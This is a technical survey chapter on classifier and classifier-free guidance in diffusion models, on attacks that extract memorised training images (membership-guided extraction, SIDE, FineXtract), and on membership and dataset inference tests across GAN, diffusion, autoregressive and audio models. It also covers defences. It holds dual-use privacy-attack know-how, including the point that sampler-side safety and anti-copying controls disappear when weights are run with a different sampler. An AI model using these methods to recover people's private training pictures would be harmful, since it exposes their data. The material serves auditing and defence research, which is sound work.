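A diffusion model often follows its prompt only loosely. Most image generators therefore use guidance, an extra term at each denoising step that pushes the image towards the prompt. A similar term can push the image towards any other property a program can score, such as resemblance to the training data.

### Classifier guidance

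Suppose a model generates animals of all kinds and we want only corgis. Let $y$ be the label "corgi". Bayes' rule gives the distribution of noisy images that will become corgis:

$$p(x_t \mid y) = \frac{p(x_t)\,p(y \mid x_t)}{p(y)}$$

Now take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to $x_t$. The term $p(y)$ doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla\log p(x_t) + \nabla\log p(y \mid x_t)$$

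The first term on the right is the score, which the diffusion model already estimates. The second is the slope of a classifier, which shows how to change the pixels to make "corgi" more probable. This classifier has to classify images at every noise level, so an ordinary image classifier won't do.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained such classifiers and multiplied their slope by a guidance scale $s$. Since the score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed and its size rescaled, guidance amounts to a correction to the noise prediction:

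$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla\log p(y \mid x_t)$$

If a pixel value has a noise prediction of 0.2, a signal share of 0.64 and a classifier slope of −0.5, the corrected prediction at a scale of 1 is $0.2 + 0.6\times 0.5 = 0.5$.

Bayes' rule calls for a scale of 1, but a larger one often works better. Dhariwal and Nichol used a classifier to guide a model trained without labels towards images of corgis. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the right class, but they didn't look like corgis to a human. At a scale of 10, that probability rose to nearly 100%, and the images did look like corgis. A scale of $s$ has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.8 and another 0.4, a scale of 1 favours the first by a factor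 of 2, and a scale of 10 favours it by a factor of 1,024.

### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. They were concerned that classifier guidance might improve scores such as FID, which rely on an image-recognition network, simply by producing images that fool such networks. Their method applies Bayes' rule in the other direction. A model that can generate images both with and without the label already contains a classifier:

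$$p(y \mid x_t) \propto \frac{p(x_t \mid y)}{p(x_t)}$$

The slope of this implicit classifier is the difference between two scores, so the correction becomes the difference between two noise predictions. Writing $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt,

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

If the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives $0.2 + 7.5\times 0.3 = 2.45$, far outside the range of the two predictions. With a noisy value of 1.9 and a signal share of 0.64, the prediction with the prompt lowers the estimate of the clean value from about 2.2 to 2.0, while guidance lowers it to 0.54.

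One network can learn to make both predictions if the developer randomly replaces the label or prompt with an empty one during training. Ho and Salimans found that doing this for 10% or 20% of examples worked about equally well, and 50% was worse. During generation, each guided denoising step takes two network passes instead of one.

The match with Bayes' rule is only approximate. If the scores were exact, their difference would be the slope of a real classifier. But the difference between two imperfect network outputs may not be the slope of any function, so the method's results justify it, rather than the derivation.

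Papers and programs use two conventions for the scale. Ho and Salimans write the formula as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$, which matches the formula above when $w = s - 1$. "No guidance" therefore means $w = 0$ or $s = 1$, while $s = 0$ means ignoring the prompt. Someone who enters 7.5 as $w$ instead of $s$ gets 2.75 in the example rather than 2.45. The rest of this section uses $s$ for classifier-free guidance.

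### Too little and too much guidance

Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely and leaves fewer of them malformed, but too much makes them resemble each other. Ho and Salimans also saw saturated colours when guidance was strong. They measured the effect of guidance on 128-by-128 ImageNet pictures using the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises easily.

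| Scale $s$ | Scale $w$ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

FID is best with slight guidance because it also measures variety, while the Inception score keeps rising as guidance increases. Dhariwal and Nichol tested classifier guidance on a model that already received the label, and found that recall, which measures variety, fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.52 at a classifier scale of 1 and 0.32 at 10. Ho and Salimans warn that this loss of variety may matter most for groups that are already rare in the data. As with GANs, a tester should calculate recall for each group, at the guidance scale the finished product will use.

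### Guiding a model towards its training set

The sampler applies any guidance term, whatever its purpose. Users of a hosted service can usually choose only the prompt and perhaps the guidance scale, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can add any term.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, used "this image is in the training set" as the condition. Their method, membership-guided extraction, puts a membership test where Dhariwal and Nichol had a classifier:

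$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla\log p(\text{member} \mid x_t)$$

The test they chose relies on the target model's own denoising errors, which tend to be smaller for training images. The test outputs only yes or no, which provides no gradient for guidance, so they replaced that output with a smooth probability that the image was in the training set. At each guided step, the program estimates the clean image, applies the test to it and moves the noisy image in the direction that increases this probability.

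An image can also pass the test without resembling any training image, just as a small change to a picture can fool a classifier. To make this harder, Mei and colleagues averaged the guidance over several copies of the estimate with random changes, such as to colour, size and position. Without this averaging, the attack found only 18 training images on CIFAR-10.

With it, the attack found 141 in 131,072 samples. Unguided generation found 55 with the DDPM sampler and 26 with DDIM. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because the new method also changed the sampler and produced four images from each starting point. Mei and colleagues therefore ran a matched control, with the guidance scale at zero and everything else the same:

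| Membership guidance scale | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images found | 6 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 141 | 58 | 56 |

The control found only 6, fewer than either baseline, so the gain comes from guidance, not the other changes. But the 141 comes from a single setting. At the neighbouring scales the attack found 70 and 58, not much more than the 55 that DDPM found without guidance. The count also fell by about half or more when the team changed the number of images per starting point. The attack's speed advantage held up better. At a scale of 60 it still found 0.39 new training images per minute, compared with 0.08 for DDPM.

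The guided attack also found more images than the baselines on other models. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it found 358 images, against 129 and 52 for the baselines. Two repeats with different random seeds found 346 and 351. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, it found 27 in 250,000 samples, against 7 and 5. Those samples came from the prompts of the 500 most duplicated images, which are the easiest to extract.

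Estimating the clean image in many steps instead of one made the guidance more accurate but did not help. The program found at most 18 different training images, though it reproduced them more than 13,800 times. An auditor should therefore count distinct images rather than total copies.

The attack normally needs white-box access to calculate the slope. Mei and colleagues also estimated the slope by changing the input slightly and measuring how the membership score changed, and still found 118 images. Estimating it this way requires access to intermediate steps that an ordinary image service doesn't offer.

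### Extraction from a model without prompts

Many researchers considered *unconditional* models, which take no prompt or label, safer from extraction because an attacker can't use a prompt to target a particular image. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) created their own labels. They generated images from the target model, grouped similar ones and discarded the looser groups. For small models, they trained a classifier to recognise the groups in noisy images, then used it to guide the model towards one group at a time. For large models, they fine-tuned the model to accept the group as a label. Building the labels requires no training data, but the main version of the attack requires the model's weights.

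Chen and colleagues recovered training images from unconditional models, and report that their labels often worked better than real prompts or classes. They also offer a proof that conditioning increases memorisation. The proof compares how closely a model of one group of training data and a model of all the training data match that group, assuming that the group is infinitely large and that its own model fits perfectly. The result would also hold for a model that had learned the group's distribution without copying any images, so the experiments are better evidence of copying than the proof.

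Mei and colleagues found 96 CIFAR-10 training images with SIDE. Their own method found 141 at one scale but fewer than 96 at every other scale they tried, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger.

Removing guidance would not make a model safe from extraction. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a way to find candidate memorized images by adding some noise to an image and then removing it, without a classifier or guidance slope.

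### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

People often fine-tune an image generator on a few pictures of a person, object or artist's style, then publish the fine-tuned model. An attacker can usually download the original model too, and compare the two to see what the new pictures changed.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, turned this difference into guidance and called the method FineXtract. They assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from its original distribution $p_{\text{old}}$ towards the distribution $q$ of the new pictures:

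$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\,q(x)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of fine-tuning. Taking logarithms and gradients, then solving for $q$, gives

$$\epsilon_q = \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{old}})$$

This is classifier-free guidance with the original model's prediction in place of the empty-prompt prediction. If the original model predicts 0.2 and the fine-tuned model predicts 0.5, the guided prediction is 1.1 when $\lambda$ is one third. The full version also uses the caption from fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows. They then generate 50 images for each training picture, group the similar ones and keep the most central image of each group.

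They tested fine-tuning with DreamBooth, which adjusts most of the model's weights, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of training pictures recovered, with the share recovered using ordinary classifier-free guidance in brackets. A network that detects copied images scored each match from 0 to 1.

| Fine-tuned models | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.6 |
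|---|---|---|
| Objects, DreamBooth | 25% (15%) | 45% (36%) |
| Artists' styles, DreamBooth | 6% (3%) | 22% (11%) |
| Objects, LoRA | 4% (1%) | 18% (5%) |
| Artists' styles, LoRA | 1% (0%) | 5% (1%) |
| Published online, DreamBooth | 13% (4%) | 38% (20%) |
| Published online, LoRA | 2% (0%) | 11% (4%) |

Wu and colleagues summarise their result as extracting about 20% of the pictures in most cases, which fits the looser threshold better than the strict one. The rows for published models cover only ten models, but they show that the risk extends beyond the controlled tests. Those tests used training sets of just 4 to 10 pictures, and extraction became harder as the number grew.

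LoRA leaked much less than DreamBooth in every comparison, so it is the safer choice for private pictures, but it still carries some risk. In a smaller test, randomly altering the training pictures reduced recovery at the looser threshold from 35% to 8% or 3%, depending on the method, but left the model's images largely unusable.

### How guidance affects copying

Guidance can also make a model copy training images when nobody is attacking it. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) examines prompts that reproduce a training image from almost any starting noise. It describes an *attraction basin*, the set of noisy images from which guided sampling ends at the memorised image. The basin is wide at the start of sampling and narrows as the noise disappears.

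If the sampler begins without guidance, the image can drift out of the basin. In one example, where steps counted down from 1,000, turning guidance on at step 779 or earlier produced the memorised image, but waiting one more update, until step 759, produced a new one. The step at which the image leaves the basin, called the *transition point*, depended on both the prompt and the starting noise in some models. In a model fine-tuned on a small dataset, it came at about step 500 for every image.

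Strengthening guidance can increase copying up to a point and then reduce it. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated 3D shapes from training captions at guidance scales from 0 to 10. They measured how close the results came to the training shapes, compared with shapes held back from training. Copying was low at 0 and 1, where quality was also poor, peaked at 3 and then declined. A larger model showed the same pattern.

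For the caption "table lamp with conical lampshade and cylindrical base", the output did not reflect the prompt at a guidance scale of 0 and closely reproduced the training lamp at 3. At 5 and 7, the output was closer to a plain cylinder. Pu and colleagues suggest that strong guidance exaggerates parts of the prompt, so the result no longer matches any one training shape. Their models were fairly small, and copying may peak at a different scale for images. An audit that tests only the default scale, or only the highest, could miss the worst copying.

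### Guidance strength as a warning sign

If a prompt leads to the same image whatever the starting noise, the prompt must be pushing hard. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measure this push as the size of the guidance term before scaling, averaged over $T$ denoising steps:

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\|$$

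A large $d$ suggests memorisation. The sampler already computes both predictions, so the check costs almost nothing and doesn't require the training data.

Wen and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion v1 with 500 prompts known to produce copies and 2,000 others that they assumed did not. With one image and only the first denoising step, the check took 0.2 seconds and caught 76% of the memorised prompts, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With 32 images and ten steps, it caught 98.8%. An earlier method, which generates many finished images and looks for near-duplicates, took 40 seconds with 16 images and caught about 52%.

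As with membership tests, most warnings will be false if memorised prompts are rare. False warnings are tolerable when they only lead to generating a different image, but not when they lead to accusing a developer of copying. Partial copies, which keep a training image's layout but change its colours or style, also give a weaker signal.

The same measure can be used to find which words are responsible. Wen and colleagues calculate how much each word would have to change to shrink the guidance term, then suggest that the user rephrase the most influential ones. Some of these were punctuation marks or words that a person would hardly suspect.

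### Delaying or reversing guidance

Jain and colleagues use the transition point as a defence. The sampler starts without guidance, measures the size of the guidance term at each step, and turns guidance on after that size drops. If the drop comes late, too few steps remain to follow the prompt well. *Opposite guidance* makes the transition happen sooner by initially pushing away from the prompt. With predictions of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and a strength of 7.5, it gives $0.2 - 7.5\times 0.3 = -2.05$. After the transition, the sampler returns to normal guidance.

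They tested the defence on a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on 10,000 images, using a similarity score on which values above 0.5 suggest a copy. Without a defence, the most similar 5% of images scored above 0.65. Delayed guidance lowered this cutoff to 0.29 but worsened the FID from 16.8 to 19.8. With opposite guidance added, the cutoff was 0.38 and the FID was 15.7, slightly better than without a defence.

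The defence did less well on 500 prompts that the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 had memorised. Delayed and opposite guidance together cut the average similarity from 0.55 to 0.26, but the most similar 5% of images still scored above 0.87, down from 0.93. A rival method that reduces the network's attention to the triggering words lowered that figure to 0.67. The images also matched their prompts less closely. A developer should therefore check the worst cases as well as the average.

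Delayed guidance adds no computing time, but the system must first detect that a prompt is memorised, because ordinary prompts have no transition point. The check by Wen and colleagues can detect this.

### Why released weights escape these controls

Developers can also use guidance to steer images away from nudity, violence or other unwanted content. Like delayed guidance, this protection is part of the sampling program and leaves the weights unchanged. Users of a hosted service can't alter that program because the provider runs it, but anyone who has the weights can run a different sampler without the protection. Wu and colleagues make the same point about defences that try to prevent copying during generation, and these defences do not weaken FineXtract.

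A developer who plans to release the weights has to reduce memorisation during training instead. Wen and colleagues propose monitoring the guidance term and skipping image–text pairs for which it grows too large. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, also lists removing duplicate training data and training with differential privacy. An auditor of an open-weight model should switch off every protection in the sampler before testing what the model can produce.

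## Testing whether a record was in the training data

A membership test computes a score for a record and checks whether that score is more typical of training records or of new ones. Each model design provides a different kind of score, so it is hard to say which leaks most.

### The score each design provides

A GAN's discriminator trains on real images, so it may rate the ones it has seen as more realistic than new ones. A tester who has the discriminator can use its output as the score. A tester who has only the generator must compare the record with generated images. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, measured the share of $n$ samples $g_i$ that fell within a small distance $r$ of the record $x$:

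$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[d(g_i,x)\le r\right]$$

The *Monte Carlo attack* works on any model that produces samples. The attacker generates many images and measures the share that are close to the record being tested. A high share suggests that the model has learned to generate images unusually close to that record, which may mean the record was in the training data.

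A VAE allows a more direct test. The tester encodes the record, decodes samples from the encoder's distribution, and measures how far the results are from the original. Training records tend to have a smaller reconstruction error. The ELBO can also serve as a score.

For an autoregressive model, the simplest score is perplexity. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) describes several refinements, including *Min-K%*, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely $k$% of tokens. Suppose every token in a five-token text has a probability of 0.5, while another text has four tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.048. Both have a perplexity of about 2. With $k = 20$, Min-K% scores the first text at −0.69 and the second at −3.04. It therefore rates the first as more likely to have been in the training data, because none of its tokens has a very low probability.

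For a diffusion model, the score is the model's squared error in predicting the noise added to the record. This is the training loss, but computed at one chosen step instead of a random one. A single noise draw gives only a rough estimate, so testers usually average over several.

### From a score to an answer

The loss-threshold test applies the same loss cut-off to every record. The tester sets the cut-off so that only 1% of known non-members fall below it, then labels every record below it a "member".

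LiRA instead judges each record against shadow models. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, applied it to diffusion models in three steps:

1. Train 16 shadow models on random halves of CIFAR-10, and compute the record's denoising error under each.
2. Fit one Gaussian to the "in" errors and another to the "out" errors.
3. Compute the record's error under the target model, and divide its "in" density by its "out" density. A ratio above a cut-off, set on known non-members, means "member".

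The made-up numbers below show why this helps. The spread of each Gaussian is in brackets.

| Record | Mean "in" error | Mean "out" error | Error under the target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street | 0.020 (0.002) | 0.026 (0.003) | 0.021 | 5.3 |
| Clear sky | 0.010 (0.001) | 0.012 (0.001) | 0.012 | 0.14 |

A loss threshold of 0.015 would classify the sky picture as a member and the street picture as a non-member. LiRA classifies both the opposite way, because only the street picture's error is low by the standard of its own picture.

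On CIFAR-10, LiRA found over 70% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%. Nasr and colleagues then averaged the error over more noise draws and over mirrored copies of each image, which raised the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 7% to 44%. Members that looked unlike the rest of the dataset were the easiest to identify, and duplicates were the hardest. When the training set may contain an identical copy of an image, it is unclear what it means to ask whether one particular copy was in it.

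Leakage also grew during training. As the FID improved, the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Developers who train longer to get slightly better images should therefore repeat the test.

### Why middle noise levels work best

Nasr and colleagues computed the error at each of 1,000 steps and found that steps 50 to 300 best separated members from non-members. At step 100, the true-positive rate was 71% at a 1% false-positive rate. On the original DDPM schedule, that step has a signal share of about 0.90.

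Their conjectured explanation is easiest to follow if we think of the network as recovering the clean image. With very little noise, the picture is almost intact, so a network can recover it without having been trained on it. With very heavy noise, too little of the picture remains for that training to help. At noise levels in between, some detail is missing, and a network trained on the picture can fill it in better than one that was not.

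Zhu, Grossklags and colleagues (2023), in *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models*, provide further evidence about the noisiest steps. They measure attacks by *AUC*, the probability that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member (50% is guessing). Against a model trained on 20,000 celebrity faces, their best attack using every step had an AUC of 77%. Dropping the noisiest quarter of the steps raised it to 98%.

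The best step can differ between models. For the small diffusion network inside MAR, Kowalczuk and colleagues found that step 500 worked best. An auditor should therefore choose the noise level using shadow models or records whose membership is already known, rather than the records being judged.

Hiding information from attackers reduces the risk without removing it. Computing the exact error requires access to the network, but some services let users see partly denoised images, and Zhu and colleagues estimated the error from those almost as well. When they assumed the wrong noise schedule, the AUC for the 20,000 faces fell to 65%. An attacker who sees only finished images can train a shadow model on them and attack that. On a model trained on 5,000 faces, this attack found 6% to 7% of members at 1% FPR with a shadow model of a different design.

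### GANs and VAEs compared with diffusion models

Hilprecht and colleagues made an early comparison of VAEs and GANs on small images. To test single records, they gave the attacker equal numbers of members and non-members and measured what share of the highest-scoring half were members. The reconstruction attack on VAEs was 57% to 99% accurate, but it has no equivalent for GANs. The Monte Carlo attack allows a fairer comparison because it works the same way on both designs. Given one set of training records and one set of new records, it picked the training set 72% to 100% of the time for VAEs and 65% to 75% of the time for GANs. Hilprecht and colleagues concluded that GANs were safer. Their figures come from 2019 models and don't include a TPR at a low FPR, so they are of little use for judging current systems.

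Diffusion models also leaked more than GANs in later tests. Nasr and colleagues trained 256 GANs on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran LiRA on the discriminator's loss. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack found fewer than 30% of members, compared with 50% for diffusion models. The GAN test favored the attacker by giving access to the discriminator, which an attacker would rarely have in practice. But the two attacks used different scores, and the discriminator's score may simply be a weaker sign of membership.

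Zhu and colleagues removed that difference by using the same attack on both designs. The attack came from GAN-Leaks, an earlier study of GANs, and needs only generated images. All four models were trained on the same 5,000 faces.

| Model | Design | FID | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Diffusion | Diffusion | 24.78 | 62% | 6.11% |
| Guided Diffusion | Diffusion | 22.46 | 59% | 5.14% |
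| PGGAN | GAN | 55.28 | 57% | 4.04% |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 25.89 | 51% | 1.02% |

As expected, the GANs leaked less than the diffusion models, but the two GANs differed from each other more than PGGAN differed from either diffusion model. StyleGAN leaked far less than the diffusion models while producing images nearly as good, and PGGAN leaked almost as much as Guided Diffusion even though its images were much worse.

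The gap may exist because a diffusion network is trained directly to reduce its error on each training image, whereas a GAN's generator learns about those images only through the discriminator. A diffusion model's noising process is also fixed and public, so an attacker can reproduce it exactly. An attacker who has only a GAN's generator must search for a code that produces something close to the record.

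### Pooling evidence with dataset inference

Dataset inference compares the scores of a whole collection with those of similar records that the model never saw. Kowalczuk and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Collect suspected members and an equal number of confirmed non-members from the same source.
2. Run several membership tests on every record.
3. Rescale each test's scores to lie between 0 and 1, then add them up for each record.
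4. Use a *t*-test to check whether the suspected members' average is higher than chance would explain, at a significance level of 1%.

With $n$ records in each group, average scores $\bar s$ and variances $v$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar s_{\text{suspect}} - \bar s_{\text{non-member}}}{\sqrt{(v_{\text{suspect}} + v_{\text{non-member}})/n}}$$

For large groups, the threshold is about 2.33. A typical test reaches it with about 1,080 records in each group if the averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 43 if they differ by half a standard deviation. The number of records needed is therefore another measure of leakage, and a smaller number means more leakage.

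The calculation also shows that, with enough records, any consistent difference between the two groups becomes statistically significant, even one unrelated to training. This is the method's main danger. For instance, a photographer's published pictures may be better composed than the unpublished ones used for comparison.

### Autoregressive image models compared with diffusion models

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested 11 autoregressive image models and eight diffusion models trained on ImageNet. They drew 10,000 members from ImageNet's training set and 10,000 non-members from its validation set. Tests designed for language models did poorly on most of the autoregressive models. They improved these tests for VAR and RAR by measuring how much the correct class label raises each token's probability. A model trained on an image has also learned to connect it with its label, so the increase tends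 to be larger for members.

Against VAR-d30, the largest model, this raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 16.68% to 94.57%. The strongest available attack on diffusion models reached at most 6.38% on the ones tested. Dataset inference needed four samples for VAR-d30 and at least 200 for the diffusion models.

Those figures come from attacks tailored to each design, so part of the difference might reflect better attacks on autoregressive models. To check this, the team ran a plain loss-threshold test on every model.

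| Model | TPR at 1% FPR, tailored attack | TPR at 1% FPR, plain loss | Samples for dataset inference, tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d16 | 3.05% | 1.50% | 100 |
| VAR-d30 | 94.57% | 4.95% | 4 |
| RAR-XL | 26.14% | 3.40% | 20 |
| RAR-XXL | 49.80% | 5.73% | 8 |
| MAR-H | 3.40% | 1.61% | 300 |
| Eight diffusion models | 6.38% at most | 0.84% to 1.08% | 200 or more |

The order stays the same under the plain test, but the gap shrinks from 88 percentage points to about 5. The plain test isn't neutral either, because for diffusion models it used one noise draw at a random step, and Nasr and colleagues had already shown that the choice of step matters greatly. VAR and RAR give an exact loss without this randomness. The tailored comparison is still useful to an auditor who wants to know what the best known attack can do today. But it doesn't measure how much information each model holds,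 and a better diffusion attack could narrow the gap.

Model size also complicates the comparison. The largest autoregressive models had, on average, two to three times as many weights as the diffusion models. Size had a correlation of 0.93 with the attack's TPR among the autoregressive models and 0.87 across all 19 models. Across the same 19, the correlation between being autoregressive and TPR was only 0.38.

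RAR-XL and MAR-H are better matched, with about 950 million weights each. RAR-XL, which outputs token probabilities, leaked 26.14%, while MAR-H, which trains with a denoising loss, leaked 3.40%. The models differ in other ways too, but this suggests that exposing exact probabilities makes attacks easier. Kowalczuk and colleagues also argue that an autoregressive model leaks more because each training image gives it many predictions to learn from, but their evidence for this is mixed. RAR-L makes 256 predictions per image, and VAR-d20, a model of similar size, makes 10. RAR-L leaked more under the plain test (2.10% against 1.67%) but slightly less under the tailored one (8.66% against 9.26%).

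The order doesn't carry over to sound. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, applied dataset inference to two models of each design:

| Model | Design | Weights | Training data | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | Autoregressive | 285 million | 4,000 hours | 900 |
| FIGARO | Autoregressive | 88 million | 176,000 music files | 300 |
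| AudioLDM2 | Diffusion | 1.5 billion | 29,500 hours | 300 |
| TANGO | Diffusion | 866 million | 46,000 clips | 20 |

Here the diffusion models needed no more samples than the autoregressive ones, but they were also larger, and TANGO had a small training set. Tests on single recordings were close to guessing for every model except TANGO, where the best test found about 17% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Proboszcz and colleagues point out that a media company could supply several hundred samples, but an individual artist may not be able to.

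### Differentially private GANs and diffusion models

A given differential privacy budget sets the same limit on leakage for any design, but a model may leak less than that limit. Sebag and colleagues trained GANs and diffusion models on handwritten digits with the same privacy budgets and attacked both using 20 shadow models. They trained some GANs with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update and others with a number that adapted during training. The table gives the attack's AUC, with the FID in brackets.

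| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | GAN, fixed | GAN, adaptive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 74% (5.1) | not tested | 75% (3.1) |
| 10 | 53% (39.7) | 51% (18.6) | 60% (14.1) |
| 5 | 50% (101.8) | 49% (34.1) | 55% (30.2) |
| 1 | 49% (183.2) | 48% (73.2) | 52% (72.9) |

Without privacy protection, the GANs and diffusion models leaked about equally. With it, attacks on the GANs quickly became no better than guessing, while the diffusion models still leaked slightly. Poor image quality doesn't fully explain this difference, because at a privacy budget of 1 the adaptive GAN and the diffusion model had almost the same FID.

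Sebag and colleagues explain the gap through *stability*, the most that removing one training record can change the loss on any record. With $m$ training records, a cap of $C$ on each record's gradient and step sizes $\eta_t$, they derive the bound

$$\text{change in loss} \le \frac{2LC}{m}\sum_t \eta_t$$

Here $L$ is how steeply the loss can change with the weights. A more stable model gives an attacker less to detect.

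In a GAN, only the discriminator sees real data and needs private training. The generator learns from the protected discriminator, so training it adds no privacy loss. A diffusion model trains on the real data itself, usually for more steps, and its loss gives heavy weight to errors at low noise. For data with a standard deviation of 0.5, the weight in the version used is 5 at a noise standard deviation of 1 and 104 at 0.1. These weights increase $L$ and loosen the bound.

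However, a looser upper bound doesn't prove that a model leaks more. The comparison also used different attacks, LiRA on the diffusion models and a classifier of discriminator scores on the GANs. The measured gap is small and comes from a single simple dataset. Nasr and colleagues tried to train diffusion models privately on CIFAR-10 and consistently failed, even with an $\varepsilon$ of around 50. The comparison is a reason to test private models as well as report their $\varepsilon$, but it isn't enough to justify choosing a GAN for a more complex dataset.

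### Why high scores may not carry over to real systems

Many of these experiments used small training sets, repeated many times during training. A large image generator may train on billions of pictures, so each has less influence. Zhu and colleagues' results show how quickly the signal can fade. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for attacks that use partly denoised images, all against the same diffusion design.

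| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 41.57% | 51.06% |
| 30,000 | 10.06% | 34.14% |
| 40,000 | 4.48% | 6.06% |

Tests on fine-tuned models can mislead in the same way. Researchers often fine-tune a public model on some pictures and then try to detect those pictures. According to Qi and colleagues, the model memorises the new pictures much more strongly than the data from its original training, or *pre-training*. Detecting the new pictures is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect pre-training data.

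A badly chosen set of non-members can also create a false signal. Zhu and colleagues found 24% to 26% of members at 1% FPR on Stable Diffusion, but their members came from LAION, a huge collection of web pictures, and their non-members came from COCO. Qi and colleagues criticise another study for the same choice, because the two collections differ in the objects they show and in how detailed their captions are. An attack could score well by recognising LAION pictures, even if the model had memorised nothing.

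When Qi and colleagues drew both the training images and the non-training images from LAION, the plain loss test had an AUC of only 52% to 54% on three versions of Stable Diffusion. Several more elaborate attacks did no better, including CLiD, the diffusion attack in Kowalczuk and colleagues' comparison.

### Building a fair test set

A tester can check for mismatched groups by training a classifier to separate members from non-members without using the generative model. If the classifier does better than guessing, the groups differ, and a membership test might be detecting that difference. Qi and colleagues ran this check on their own data and found accuracy close to chance.

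Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, found that membership tests also often mistake a model's own outputs for its training data, because the model gives both a high probability. They compared 169 training images that RAR-XXL had memorised with the copies it generated. The best existing test separated originals from copies with an AUC of only 62%.

Their own method reached 97.5% by first removing images that the autoencoder reconstructs with unusually small error, then applying a membership test to the rest. A generated image has already passed through the decoder, so encoding and decoding it again changes it less than it would change a photograph. This matters for pictures collected from the web, where a suspected training image may be an output of the model.

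Developers can avoid most of these problems by holding back a random sample of records before training, so that members and non-members come from the same source. Proboszcz and colleagues argue that providers should do this routinely and publish how they split the data, because outsiders otherwise have no reliable set of non-members.

The developer can also test for leakage with one training run, instead of the many that LiRA needs, by creating artificial records called *canaries* and adding a random subset of them to the training data. The developer then checks whether the model has a lower loss on the added canaries than on the others. Nasr and colleagues used images of random noise as canaries, and some reached the test's highest possible score after appearing only twice in the training data. Such images are deliberately unusual, so their scores suggest how bad leakage could be rather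 than how much a typical photograph leaks.

### Varying the caption instead of the image

Qi and colleagues' answer to the weak signal from pre-training data is SD-MIA, published in May 2026. It needs only finished images, so it works on a hosted service. Most earlier attacks altered the image and measured how well the model restored it. SD-MIA leaves the image alone and alters its caption:

1. Take the picture's caption, or have another model write one.
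2. Ask a language model to reword it, change its style or change some of its content, while keeping it reasonably close to the original.
3. Generate ten images from each new caption.
4. Measure how closely each result matches the picture, comparing both the images and descriptions of them.
5. Average the closest matches and compare the result with the score for the unaltered caption.

The idea is that training on a captioned picture also ties similar captions to that picture. Slightly changing a member's caption should therefore still produce images like the original, with less variation than the same changes to a non-member's caption would produce. Averaging only the closest matches reduces the effect of random variation between generated images.

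On four versions of Stable Diffusion, SD-MIA had an AUC of 66% to 67% and identified 14% to 18% of members at 5% FPR. The strongest earlier black-box attack had an AUC of 60% to 61% on the three older versions and fell below chance on version 3.5. These results show that models trained at large scale still leak some membership signal, but not enough to accuse anyone of training on a particular picture. If one candidate in 100 were a member, fewer than 4% of the images SD-MIA flagged would be members, even at its highest TPR of 18%.

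Testing pictures as a set works much better than testing them one at a time. With sets of 30 pictures, SD-MIA could distinguish training sets from other sets with an AUC above 95%. A photographer with a modest portfolio could use this method if comparable pictures that weren't used in training are available.

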